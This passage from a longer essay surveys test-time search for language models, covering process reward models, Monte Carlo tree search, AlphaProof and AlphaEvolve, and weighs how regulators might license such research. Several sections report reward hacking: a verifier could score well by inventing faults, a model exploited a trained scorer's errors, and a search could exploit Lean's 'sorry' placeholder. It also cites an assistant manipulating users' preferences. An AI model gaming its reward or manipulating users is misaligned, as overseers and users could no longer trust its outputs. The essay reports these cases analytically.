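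Snell and colleagues then asked when a small model with extra inference compute beats a larger one. Let the larger model have M times as many parameters, and let R be the number of tokens the developer expects to generate in use, divided by the number used in pretraining. The larger model costs M times as much both to train and to run. A developer who keeps the small model and spends the whole saving on inference can multiply its inference compute by

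k = M + 3(M − 1)/R

The 3 is there because training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and inference takes about two. With M = 14 and R = 0.16, k is about 258. With R = 22, k is only about 16, because the training saving is spread over many more answers.

The small model did better on easy and medium questions and when R was low, while the larger one did better on the hardest questions and when R was high. The comparison favors the small model somewhat, since the larger one gave a single answer with no search. The researchers also sorted questions by difficulty using known answers and 2,048 samples per question, and did not count the compute this took. Even so, under a cap on training compute, search can make up for some of the missing training, especially for a developer who needs few answers. Snell and colleagues expect R to be low when a developer uses search to improve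 the model itself, as in Project E.

### How often to check

A line break is an arbitrary place to check a solution. In *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that PRM scores often barely changed from one step to the next. They built a search with an adjustable interval g, the number of steps between checks. The search is ordinary beam search when g = 1 and best-of-N when g equals the length of a solution.

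A strong mathematics model did best on MATH-500 when the verifier checked its work every three steps. It reached about 88% accuracy this way, while checking every step took roughly four times the compute to reach 87.5%. A weaker general-purpose model needed a check at every step. With a large compute budget, using a bigger verifier less often worked better than using a small one constantly.

This complicates a rule that regulates techniques by name. A license requirement for "beam search" but not for best-of-N would have to specify which values of g it covers, and a developer could choose g separately for each problem.

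### Verifiers that write out their reasoning

Many newer verifiers write a critique before giving a verdict, which gives a reader something to check, unlike a bare score. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one for mathematical proofs, which often have no final number to compare with an answer key. The verifier lists the faults it finds and scores the whole proof 0, 0.5 or 1.

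Mathematicians scored a set of proofs, and training rewarded the verifier with 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its score and s is theirs. The verifier could therefore get the full reward for a flawed proof by giving the right score and reporting a fault that did not exist. To prevent this, the researchers trained a second model to check whether the reported faults existed, and made that model's rating part of the verifier's reward. The average rating of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. In the last two rounds of training, repeated critiques and checks replaced human labels entirely.

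For the hardest problems, the system began with 64 proofs and wrote 64 critiques of each. It took the 64 best proofs, rewrote each one in response to eight of its critiques, and repeated this until a proof passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds. Human experts judged that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

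*OmniVerifier-C1* (2026) criticizes verifiers that write critiques for still ending in a coarse yes or no, which makes a poor training signal. PRMs remain strongest in mathematics, but *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that they typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than ordinary language models told to criticize each step. It is often unclear whether a software agent's action, such as editing a file, was correct until the task ends. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that PRMs for agents therefore have to estimate the value of an action from eventual outcomes. Results outside mathematics are respectable but not close to reliable. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), a PRM that scores the reasoning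 behind software tests judged 77% of steps correctly.

### A scorer as a target for regulation

Like the trained verifier of Cobbe and colleagues, a PRM is easier to identify under a rule than the best-of-N loop is. An inspector could ask for Project D's set of labeled steps as well as its training run and weights.

Newer designs leave less to inspect. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes PRIME, a method that derives step rewards from outcome labels alone, without a separate set of step labels. The final DeepSeekMath-V2 model both writes proofs and checks them, so it doesn't need a separate scorer.

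*PRISM* (2026) uses no specially trained scorer. Its "process reward model" is the same open-weight model that writes the solutions, prompted to check each step. The program copies high-scoring solutions, drops weak ones, has the model revise the rest, and usually keeps a revision only if its score is higher. With this method, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reached 90.0% on the 2025 AIME competition, ahead of the much larger gpt-oss-120b run without search. A ban on training PRMs would not cover this method, as with other self-checking. A ban on models that "score each step" would not cover DeepSeekMath-V2, which scores whole proofs, but it might cover a tutoring system like the one in *MathEDU* (2025), which picks out the wrong equations in a student's work.

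A compute threshold would probably miss this research too. Labeling all 440,000 *Math-Shepherd* solutions with a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, assuming six steps per solution and an average of 150 tokens per continuation. This is less than a hundredth of a 10²² FLOP threshold.

A restriction on new PRMs could have some effect even though older ones are public. A PRM works less well on a generator it wasn't trained for, so developers want a new one when their models improve. A ban would keep them from getting one, but they could prompt a model to do the checking instead.

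### Safety research and licensing by purpose

The main objection to restricting PRMs is that safety researchers want them too. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant that is trained to maximize its users' overall satisfaction and might learn to steer them toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people judge each action separately, a later change in their preferences earns no extra reward for the action that caused it, so training doesn't encourage the manipulation. Step scores also help evaluators find bad reasoning behind right answers. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) uses a PRM for this in a benchmark of language models' reasoning.

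Lightman and colleagues argue that the gain in accuracy is itself good for safety. Safer methods often reduce performance, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax. In their experiments the safer method also performed better, which gives developers a reason to adopt it, though Lightman and colleagues don't know whether this holds outside mathematics. Under a rule that restricts research by its effects, however, the same result counts against the research, because the better a PRM works as a safety tool, the more likely it is to exceed a limit on capability gains.

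A regulator could license research by purpose, for example by letting a group train a process reward model to audit models but forbidding its use to guide a search. Usage records would help enforce this, because an auditor mostly scores finished answers, while a beam search scores many partial solutions to the same problem and sends the best ones back to the generator.

The license would need exceptions, because Lightman and colleagues measured the quality of their PRM by running best-of-N with it. A regulator could allow that on a fixed set of test problems. An exception for training would be more difficult, because the protection against manipulation that Uesato and colleagues describe comes from using step scores as a training reward, which is also how *Math-Shepherd* made Mistral-7B better at mathematics. The license would have to either allow both the safety method and the capability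 gain or forbid both.

Licensing by purpose also works only while the license holder controls the scorer. A laboratory can keep its PRM on its own servers and log every call, but Project D plans to publish its weights, after which anyone can connect them to a search program like Project C's. The regulator could require license holders to keep the weights secret, but independent auditors would then need the laboratory's permission to use the scorer.

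## Monte Carlo tree search

A process reward model can guide Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) as well as beam search. Unlike beam search, which permanently discards the partial solutions it ranks low, MCTS can keep every branch it has opened. It mostly explores the branches that have done best so far, and returns to a neglected one when those give poor results. Programmers developed MCTS to play the board game Go, and some language model systems use one of its original formulas unchanged.

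### Selection, expansion, evaluation and backup

MCTS builds a tree of positions. In Go a position is the state of the board, and in a mathematics problem it is the question plus the reasoning written so far. The program runs many trials, each in four stages:

1. Selection: starting at the root, the program follows the branch with the highest selection score at each fork, until it reaches a position whose next moves are not yet in the tree.
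2. Expansion: it adds those moves as new branches.
3. Evaluation: it estimates how good the position is. Early Go programs did this by playing random moves to the end of the game and recording who won.
4. Backup: it goes back along the path to the root, adding the result to each position's total and one to its visit count.

When the trials run out, the program usually plays the move it has visited most. The best-known selection score is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees":

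score = mean + c × √(ln N / n)

Here the mean is the branch's average result so far, n is the number of times the program has visited the branch, N is the number of visits to its parent, and c is a constant that the developer chooses. Suppose that c = 1 and the parent has had 20 visits:

| Branch | Mean result | Visits | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 12 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| Second | 0.5 | 5 | 0.77 | 1.27 |
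| Third | 0.4 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.40 |

The program tries the third branch next. That branch has the worst average, but three trials are too few to rule it out. If the new trial returns 0, the branch's mean falls to 0.3 and its score to about 1.17, and the next trial goes to the second branch. A smaller c makes the program explore less. With c = 0.1, it would have returned to the first branch instead of trying the third.

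A branch's bonus grows slowly for as long as the program doesn't try it, so the program eventually returns to every branch. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, who published UCT in 2006, proved that the chance of choosing a wrong first move approaches zero as the number of trials grows. The proof assumes that the results come from real outcomes of the game.

UCT treats all untried moves alike, which wastes trials when most of them are bad. AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind, therefore added a prior, a neural network's guess at how likely each move is to be the right one. The version of the rule that became standard is

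score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the mean result and P is the prior. If a network gives the three branches above priors of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, their scores are 0.84, 0.65 and 0.51, and the program returns to the first branch. With equal priors the scores would be 0.71, 0.75 and 0.77, and it would try the third. A good prior saves a great many trials, while a bad one can keep the program away from the right move for a long time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the same formula for steps of reasoning, with P as the probability that the language model itself assigns to a step.

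### From Go to chemistry

Go was hard for older search methods because a position typically has a couple of hundred legal moves, and nobody had written a good formula for judging who was ahead. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, published and named Monte Carlo tree search in 2006. Kocsis and Szepesvári published UCT the same year. They adapted it from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines while wasting as little money as possible on the others.

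In 2016, AlphaGo combined the search with two networks. One supplied the prior, and the other estimated who would win from a given position. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) without human games. It played against itself, using search to choose its moves. Its developers then trained the network to predict the moves the search selected and the winner of each game, and the improved network made the next round of search stronger. Project E follows the same cycle with a language model.

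In 2018, Marwin Segler, Mike Preuss and Mark Waller used MCTS to plan chemical syntheses much as Project B does, with a prior from a network trained on published reactions. In a blind comparison, chemists rated the program's routes, on average, as equal to those in the literature. Other researchers used systems based on AlphaZero to find faster algorithms for multiplying matrices and sorting lists. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) cites both results alongside the Go papers.

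### Nodes, priors and values for language

The rules of Go define the legal moves and determine the winner, but a developer who applies MCTS to a language model has to decide what counts as a move and how to determine the result.

Most systems use moves larger than a single token, because a model may have a hundred thousand tokens to choose from at every point in an answer thousands of tokens long. Wei and colleagues describe three designs. A node can hold all the reasoning so far, which gives the scorer the full context. It can hold a single step, which is simpler to score. Or it can hold a complete solution, in which case each move rewrites the whole answer and the tree records successive revisions. Smaller units let the program steer more precisely but make the tree larger.

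The number of possible next steps is still practically unlimited, so the program has the model write a few, often about eight, and ignores the rest. If none of them is the right step, searching below them will not help. Counting visits is also harder than in Go, where every move is distinct. Two branches of text may express the same idea in different words, and the program will then explore that idea twice. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) replaces each branch's separate count with a learned estimate that carries over between similar decisions. This improved results over strong versions of MCTS in mathematics with tools and in information-search tasks.

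The search can estimate a position's value from sampled continuations, as in *Math-Shepherd*, from a process reward model, or from the language model's rating of its own work. Wei and colleagues recommend passing the best result up the tree when a test suite can show whether a program works, since one working program is enough, and passing up the average when scores are noisy, as in mathematics. Across the studies they survey, using 20 to 30% of the compute for evaluation worked well.

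Two systems from 2023, Tree of Thoughts and RAP (Reasoning via Planning), became templates for later systems. Tree of Thoughts had a model propose and rate several next "thoughts", then used the ratings to guide a breadth-first or depth-first search, without Monte Carlo statistics. RAP used MCTS and had the language model predict both the state that a step would lead to and the reward for reaching it. *TSLM* (2026) identifies inefficiency as their main weakness, since both need many calls to the model and a separate program to manage those calls.

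### rStar-Math

*rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, Microsoft Research Asia, 2025) applied AlphaZero's cycle to small language models. It used the 2006 UCT formula with c = 2. Each step of a solution had a sentence of reasoning and some Python code, and the program discarded any step whose code failed to run. Each trial added 1 to the scores of its steps if it ended in the right answer and subtracted 1 if it didn't.

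After many trials, these totals separated good steps from bad ones, but they were too noisy to serve as exact scores. The researchers therefore took the two best and two worst candidates at each step and trained a scorer only to rank the good ones above the bad. They also trained the generator on the two best correct solutions to each problem, then searched again with both new models.

They did this four times on 747,000 problems, and the share with at least one correct solution rose from 60% to 90%. They examined 20 of the problems still unsolved and found that 19 had wrong answers in the key.

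| Accuracy (%) | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training | 58.8 | 0.0 |
| After four rounds, one answer | 78.4 | 26.7 |
| After four rounds, best-of-N with an outcome reward model | 82.6 | 26.7 |
| After four rounds, MCTS with the step scorer | 89.4 | 50.0 |
| The same with 64 solutions per problem | 90.0 | 53.3 |
| OpenAI's o1-preview | 85.5 | 44.6 |

Almost two-thirds of the improvement on MATH came from the change in the model's weights, and the rest came from search at inference time. The table doesn't isolate MCTS's contribution to the lead over best-of-N, because the two systems used different scorers. They also used different amounts of compute for the same number of solutions, since the search generated 32 candidates for every step. An average AIME solution took 15,693 tokens, so 64 solutions took about a million tokens.

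The scorer mattered more than the generator. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model gave better single answers on MATH than the trained 7-billion-parameter model (85.6% against 78.4%), but its own outcome reward model raised its score by only 0.2 points, and it finished behind the smaller model.

The first round needed the most compute, because Guan and colleagues had no good small model yet and used one with 236 billion parameters. The round took about two weeks on 80 H100 chips. At full speed those chips could perform about 10²³ operations in that time, but generating text usually uses only a fraction of their capacity, so the round could fall on either side of a 10²² FLOP limit on experiments. It might not count toward a training-compute threshold, because it was inference.

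### Running trials in parallel

Best-of-N can draw all its samples at once, but each MCTS trial has to wait for earlier ones because it depends on their results. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reduces the wait by counting a trial as a visit as soon as it starts. In the example with equal priors, once one worker starts a trial on the third branch, that branch's count rises to 4 and its score falls to 0.71, so a second worker takes the second branch instead.

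Their system also stops a search when every open branch has fallen below the passing mark. It scores a solution by multiplying the scores of its steps, and no step can score above 1, so adding steps can never raise a branch back to the mark. Land and Doig used the same reasoning in branch and bound, but they bounded the true objective value of a plan. This system bounds only the scorer's estimate, so it may abandon a problem that it could have solved. The strict test stopped only about 5% of searches on MATH-500, and Kim and colleagues loosened it by ignoring branches whose first step scored badly.

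With the freed capacity going to other searches, the time within which 99% of requests finished fell by a factor of up to 2.83 compared with one-at-a-time MCTS. Accuracy changed little on MATH-500:

| Accuracy (%) on MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 72.9 | 87.1 |
| MCTS, one trial at a time | 75.3 | 88.3 |
| MCTS with all the changes | 74.8 | 87.6 |

On 40 competition problems, the full system solved three fewer than plain MCTS with the Qwen model, too small a difference to mean much. MCTS generated fewer tokens than beam search for similar accuracy.

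*Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) found that AlphaZero-style search became less accurate with a large number of trials on school mathematics and on Game24, a puzzle about making 24 from four numbers. The paper's remedy includes sequential halving, which gives all candidates the same number of trials, drops the worse half, and repeats.

### Search inside the model's own text

In January 2025, the month rStar-Math came out, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched OpenAI's o1 on the AIME. The paper on the model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), is unusual in describing two methods that the developers tried and dropped.

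One was the process reward model (PRM). They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step is correct, since automatic labels were poor and human labels did not scale. When they used a trained scorer as the reward, the model learned to exploit the scorer's mistakes, and retraining the scorer took more compute. They considered PRMs useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but not worth the added computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

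The other approach was Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). Following AlphaZero, the researchers used a value model to guide the search for answers, then trained the language model and the value model on the results. Text has far more possible continuations than chess, so they limited how far the search could extend each node, and it got stuck in local optima. The value model guided every step but was hard to train well, and the cycle of search and training stalled because the value model did not steadily improve.

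Guan and colleagues got the same cycle to work for four rounds, so the failure was not inevitable. Their task was easier because they had mathematics problems with known answers, code they could run, and a scorer that only had to rank steps. DeepSeek's developers warn that their experience doesn't prove the methods can't produce good reasoning models. They add that MCTS can improve answers at inference if a good value model is available.

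What worked for them was simpler. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and a program checked whether each final answer was right. Training then made the text of the better answers more likely and that of the worse ones less likely, in proportion to

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is the answer's reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards. If four answers are right and earn 1 while the other twelve earn 0, the right ones get +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. This method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), needs no step scores, value model or tree.

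DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version trained only this way, went from 15.6% to 77.9% accuracy on the AIME. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives without being shown how. In one solution, it stopped while squaring an equation, wrote "Wait, wait", and restarted from the first line. The finished DeepSeek-R1 used fewer than 7,000 reasoning tokens on simple contest problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

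The model is now doing something like a search, but the same weights propose the steps, judge them and decide when to turn back. Hariri and colleagues classify this as single-trajectory scaling, because the model only ever has one unfinished answer. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructed the trees implicit in models' written reasoning about a game. Models that searched more won more often. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b built larger trees and won more at high reasoning effort than at medium. Its weights were the same at both settings, so the extra reasoning must have caused the improvement. However, the higher setting lengthens all of the model's reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from exploring more branches.

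### When external search still pays

Sampling several answers still helps a model that reasons at length, because a new attempt can avoid an early mistake made in another. DeepSeek-R1 solved 79.8% of AIME problems with one answer and 86.7% with a majority vote of 64, and at least one of the 64 was right on 90.0%. The same vote raised the score of GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, from 9.3% to only 13.4%. Sampling therefore adds to the gains from reinforcement learning but is a poor substitute for that training.

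There is less evidence that MCTS in particular helps models that already reason at length. Kim and colleagues ran their experiments on ordinary models. Wei and colleagues advise against tree search on tasks without a reliable check, on easy questions, and wherever checking would use up most of the budget.

Search may help more in training when a model almost never finds a right answer by itself. In *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on questions that require combining several facts. With GRPO, its accuracy fell from 4.0% to 2.1%. With a version of GRPO that used tree search to find training examples, it ended at 3.9%, no better than without training. On a larger Llama model, the tree-search version raised accuracy from 6.6% to 7.5%. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* also notes that training with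 tree search can bring only modest gains over GRPO.

Xu and colleagues identify two weaknesses that tree search shares with best-of-N. Feedback often arrives only at the end, and every candidate extends text the model was already likely to write. Their program instead splits a problem into smaller goals that it can check separately. It also combines existing solutions, for example by joining the first half of one to the second half of another. In training, the program produced gains where the other methods mostly failed. At inference, it outperformed MCTS and majority voting on mathematics and programming problems with the same compute.

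### What a rule on tree search would cover

The same MCTS program can serve all three fields if the user supplies different parts:

| | Go | Chemical synthesis | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Stones on the board | Molecules still to make | Question and reasoning so far |
| Moves | Legal placements of a stone | Known reactions run backward | Steps that the model writes |
| Prior | Network trained on games | Network trained on reactions | The model's own probabilities |
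| Result | Who won | Whether the chemist can buy every ingredient | Answer key, test suite or trained scorer |

The selection formula, the visit counts and the backup are the same code in every column, and improvements to them carry over. For example, Kim and colleagues took the idea of counting unfinished trials from a 2018 paper on parallel MCTS that did not involve language models. A license requirement for research on tree search would therefore cover the board-game proof in Project A, the chemists' planner in Project B and the library in Project C.

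The convergence theorem is also the same mathematics in each field, but its guarantee is weaker for language models. When a trained scorer supplies the results, more trials lead the search toward the answer that the scorer rates highest, which may be wrong. A tighter bound like the one in Project A would speed up that search without improving the scorer. The last column of the table lists the work specific to language models: training step scorers, choosing the size of a step and recognizing when two branches express the same idea. A rule that defines its scope by the object of research could cover that work without covering Projects A and B.

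A rule that names tree search would also miss much of what it was meant to restrict. Xu and colleagues' program can build a candidate from two parents, so its record of solutions is not strictly a tree. DeepSeek-R1 keeps no tree, so an inspector looking for a program that stores partial solutions and counts visits to them would find only a model writing one long answer. *TSLM* uses supervised training to teach a model to write out the branches itself.

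The drafter could extend the rule to any model that tries, checks and backtracks in its own text. That would cover the ordinary output of every reasoning model, and a user can ask for the same behavior in a prompt. An inspector would have a better chance of finding the training run, in which DeepSeek's developers sampled 16 answers to each question and graded them. But a rule that covered that run would restrict reinforcement learning, and a laboratory could comply and still run MCTS on a finished model.

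## AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve

A trained scorer rates some wrong answers highly, and a longer search finds more of them. Google DeepMind built two systems that avoid most of this problem by using ordinary software as the verifier. AlphaProof searches for mathematical proofs and uses a proof checker to verify them. AlphaEvolve searches for better computer programs and runs each candidate to measure how well it works. Google has also used both kinds of search to improve AI models.

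### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write statements and proofs. The user builds a proof out of tactics, small programs that each carry out a logical step. In a proof that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", one tactic assumes "P and Q", and the next splits the goal into proving Q and proving P. After each tactic, Lean displays what the user may assume and what is left to prove. At the end, a program called the kernel checks the whole proof against the rules of logic.

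The share of accepted answers that are correct limits how well best-of-N can do with a pass/fail checker. For Lean, that share is 100% unless the kernel has a bug. A search could still exploit gaps around the kernel. For example, Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), the *Nature* paper on AlphaProof, describes rejecting any step that contains this placeholder. A final check confirms that each proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

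The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. People still have to do that, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out.

### Searching over tactics

AlphaProof uses a form of MCTS in which each position is a Lean proof state and each move is a tactic. A network with 3 billion parameters proposes tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. Lean runs the tactics, and the program discards any that fail. If two tactics lead to the same state, the program merges their branches, which is much harder to do when the branches are ordinary text.

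Proofs also differ from games in that a tactic may split a goal into several parts, all of which need proof. AlphaProof favors the part that looks hardest, because the proof fails without it. It also scores the position by the part that needs the most steps. A split into parts of three and seven steps therefore counts as seven steps from a proof, while a split into two five-step parts counts as five. This scoring favors even splits, though the total work is the same.

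### Training on what the search finds

In expert iteration, a developer trains a model on the solutions its search found, then searches again with the improved model. rStar-Math did this by checking solutions against an answer key. AlphaProof's network first learned from about 300,000 steps in human proofs from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. After that, it mostly needed statements to work on, since Lean could check any proofs it found.

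Few mathematicians write problems in Lean, so Hubert and colleagues had a Gemini language model translate about 1 million natural-language problems into 80 million formal statements, many for each problem. Before the 2024 olympiad, the translator correctly translated 60% of a sample of olympiad problems on the first attempt. Mistranslations did little harm in training, because even a wrong translation is a formal statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

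The training program gave priority to new problems and to problems the network solved only some of the time. It allowed more search after a failure. When a search succeeded, the network learned to predict the tactics in the proof and the number of steps remaining. The program discarded failed attempts.

The searches became more efficient as training went on. The final network solved about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems with 300 trials per problem, while early versions couldn't reach that rate even with far more trials. Translating the problems took about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip), and the loop of search and training took another 80,000.

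### Training for a single problem

When a long search failed to solve a problem, the developers ran the training loop again on that problem alone. A language model wrote hundreds of thousands of variants of it, such as special cases, generalizations and intermediate results that might help. AlphaProof then trained on the variants and the original problem until it proved the original or ran out of time. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning.

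| Average compute per problem | School competitions (% solved) | Past IMO problems (% solved) | Putnam competition (% solved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3 | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7 | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 97.5 | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 99.6 | 58.3 | 56.1 |

The IMO column leaves out geometry, which Mathlib did not cover well enough. The table doesn't show how much of the gain came from training and how much from extra compute, because 50 TPU-days is a hundred times the compute of the longest search.

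At the 2024 IMO, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof proved three of them, including the hardest, which only five students solved. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers to each and AlphaProof tried to refute them. It eliminated 99% and 98% of the wrong answers on two problems, but only 7% on the hardest. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Each of AlphaProof's proofs took two to three days of training on variants of the problem, while students have nine hours for all six problems.

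### A search over programs

AlphaEvolve applies generate-and-test to computer code. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an `evaluate` function that scores any version of it. The loop then runs as follows:

```
evolve(first_program, evaluate):
    pool = [first_program and its score]
    repeat until the budget runs out:
        parent, examples = choose(pool)
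        change = generate(parent, examples, their scores)
        child = apply(change, parent)
        add child and evaluate(child) to pool
    return the best program in pool
```

Unlike best-of-N, this loop puts earlier programs and their scores into the next prompt, so one good idea can build on another. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) compares it with a version that always starts from the first program, which did worse on both tasks tested. AlphaEvolve keeps varied programs as well as high-scoring ones so that the pool doesn't fill up with near-copies of one program. It also tests new programs on easy cases first and drops the failures before running longer tests.

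AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, worked on a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines. It needed millions of samples from a small language model and did not benefit from a larger one. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines in any programming language with only thousands of samples, and it works better with a stronger model.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices, or grids of numbers, using 48 multiplications. The method works for complex numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of the usual eight. Treating each 4 × 4 matrix as four 2 × 2 blocks and applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. The reduction from 49 to 48 compounds when a program applies AlphaEvolve's method to blocks within blocks. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, five levels of blocks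 use 48⁵ multiplications instead of 49⁵, or about 10% fewer.

AlphaEvolve found the 48-multiplication method by improving a program that searches for such methods, rather than by searching for one directly. The `evaluate` function ran each version of the program from several random starting points and recorded the fewest multiplications it reached. Rounding the numbers in each method to whole or half numbers ensured the result was exact.

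Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems, most of them about finding an object with some extreme property. It matched the best known object in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. The approach works only where software can score a candidate, which excludes most laboratory experiments.

### Gains in Google's own computing

Google also used AlphaEvolve on the software that runs its data centers and trains its models:

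| What AlphaEvolve changed | Reported gain | Use outside language models |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for assigning jobs to machines | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity | All kinds of data-center work |
| Division of large matrix multiplications into tiles | 23% faster on average, cutting Gemini's training time by 1% | Limited, since Google tuned it for training Gemini |
| Low-level code for attention, a core operation in language models | 32% faster in one model | Other models of the same type, such as protein-structure predictors |

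The scheduling rule is short enough to write out. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The rule scores the machine as

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score, subject to the scheduler's other objectives. Suppose that a job needs 2 processor cores and 4 GB of memory. A machine with 4 cores and 8 GB free scores −3, since c and m are both 0.5. A machine with 2 cores and 40 GB free scores −11.2. The job would use up that machine's cores and leave 36 GB of memory that no other job could use. AlphaEvolve developed the rule in a simulator using past workloads, and Google later measured the gain across its data centers.

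AlphaEvolve sped up training by changing how the chip divides a large multiplication into tiles that fit in its memory. The arithmetic stayed the same, so the gain didn't come from the 48-multiplication method. Making the large multiplication 23% faster cut total training time by only 1% because it accounted for roughly a twentieth of that time. Novikov and colleagues call such gains moderate and say an improvement takes months to feed into the next version of AlphaEvolve.

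### Successors

In 2026 a Google DeepMind team that included developers of both systems tried formal proof search on open research problems. *Advancing mathematics research with AI-driven formal proof search* (Tsoukalas, Ruiz and colleagues) reports that the team's best agent solved 9 of 353 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. A much simpler agent, which alternated between a language model writing proofs and Lean checking them, solved the same Erdős problems but cost more on the hardest ones. Anyone with a strong language model and Lean, which is free, can therefore use much of the method.

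AlphaEvolve's successors have spread more widely. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a follow-up that applies AlphaEvolve to more mathematical problems, lists three similar open-source systems that appeared after AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks and performs well with open-weight models. Xu and colleagues' bidirectional search did better than several of these systems on open problems. Google Cloud offers AlphaEvolve itself to businesses for work such as logistics and molecular simulation. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) uses it to speed up a form of encryption that lets a computer process data without decrypting it.

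### Search in the proofs of late 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time, even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. This solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company divided AI agents into groups and let them send messages only within their own group. Some groups tried to prove that the equations never break down, and others tried to prove that they can.

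A group of nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without friction. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and put that solution in their prompts. The staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents and had received such ideas. The proof came 88 hours after the first agents were launched. By then the agents had written about 130 billion tokens on the problem, which an OpenAI researcher estimated had cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine.

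The plan resembles evolutionary search, with separate populations that occasionally exchange their best members. OpenAI's account leaves out how the agents or Codex judged which ideas were useful, how agents chose what to work on next, and whether Lean checked anything during those 88 hours. It mentions Lean only for the final step, when another model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 hours translating the finished proof into Lean and checking it. The search also built on human work. Quanta Magazine traces the main strategy to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

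*The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) roughly estimates that people would have needed 133,000 hours to translate the 166-page proof into Lean. If a model can do this in 17 hours, developers can use Lean to check many more candidate proofs, including ones written in ordinary mathematical language.

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, and Claude together produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Alpöge's account, summarized in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), he chose the direction, starting with an easier case and then moving to one in which he thought he could combine two ideas. Claude contributed a key suggestion near the end. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains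 that Alpöge released the proof as Lean code with a four-page note and no paper. Two Lean organizations endorsed it the next day. Automated checking took the place of the usual review by referees for a proof far too long for anyone to read.

### When search becomes training

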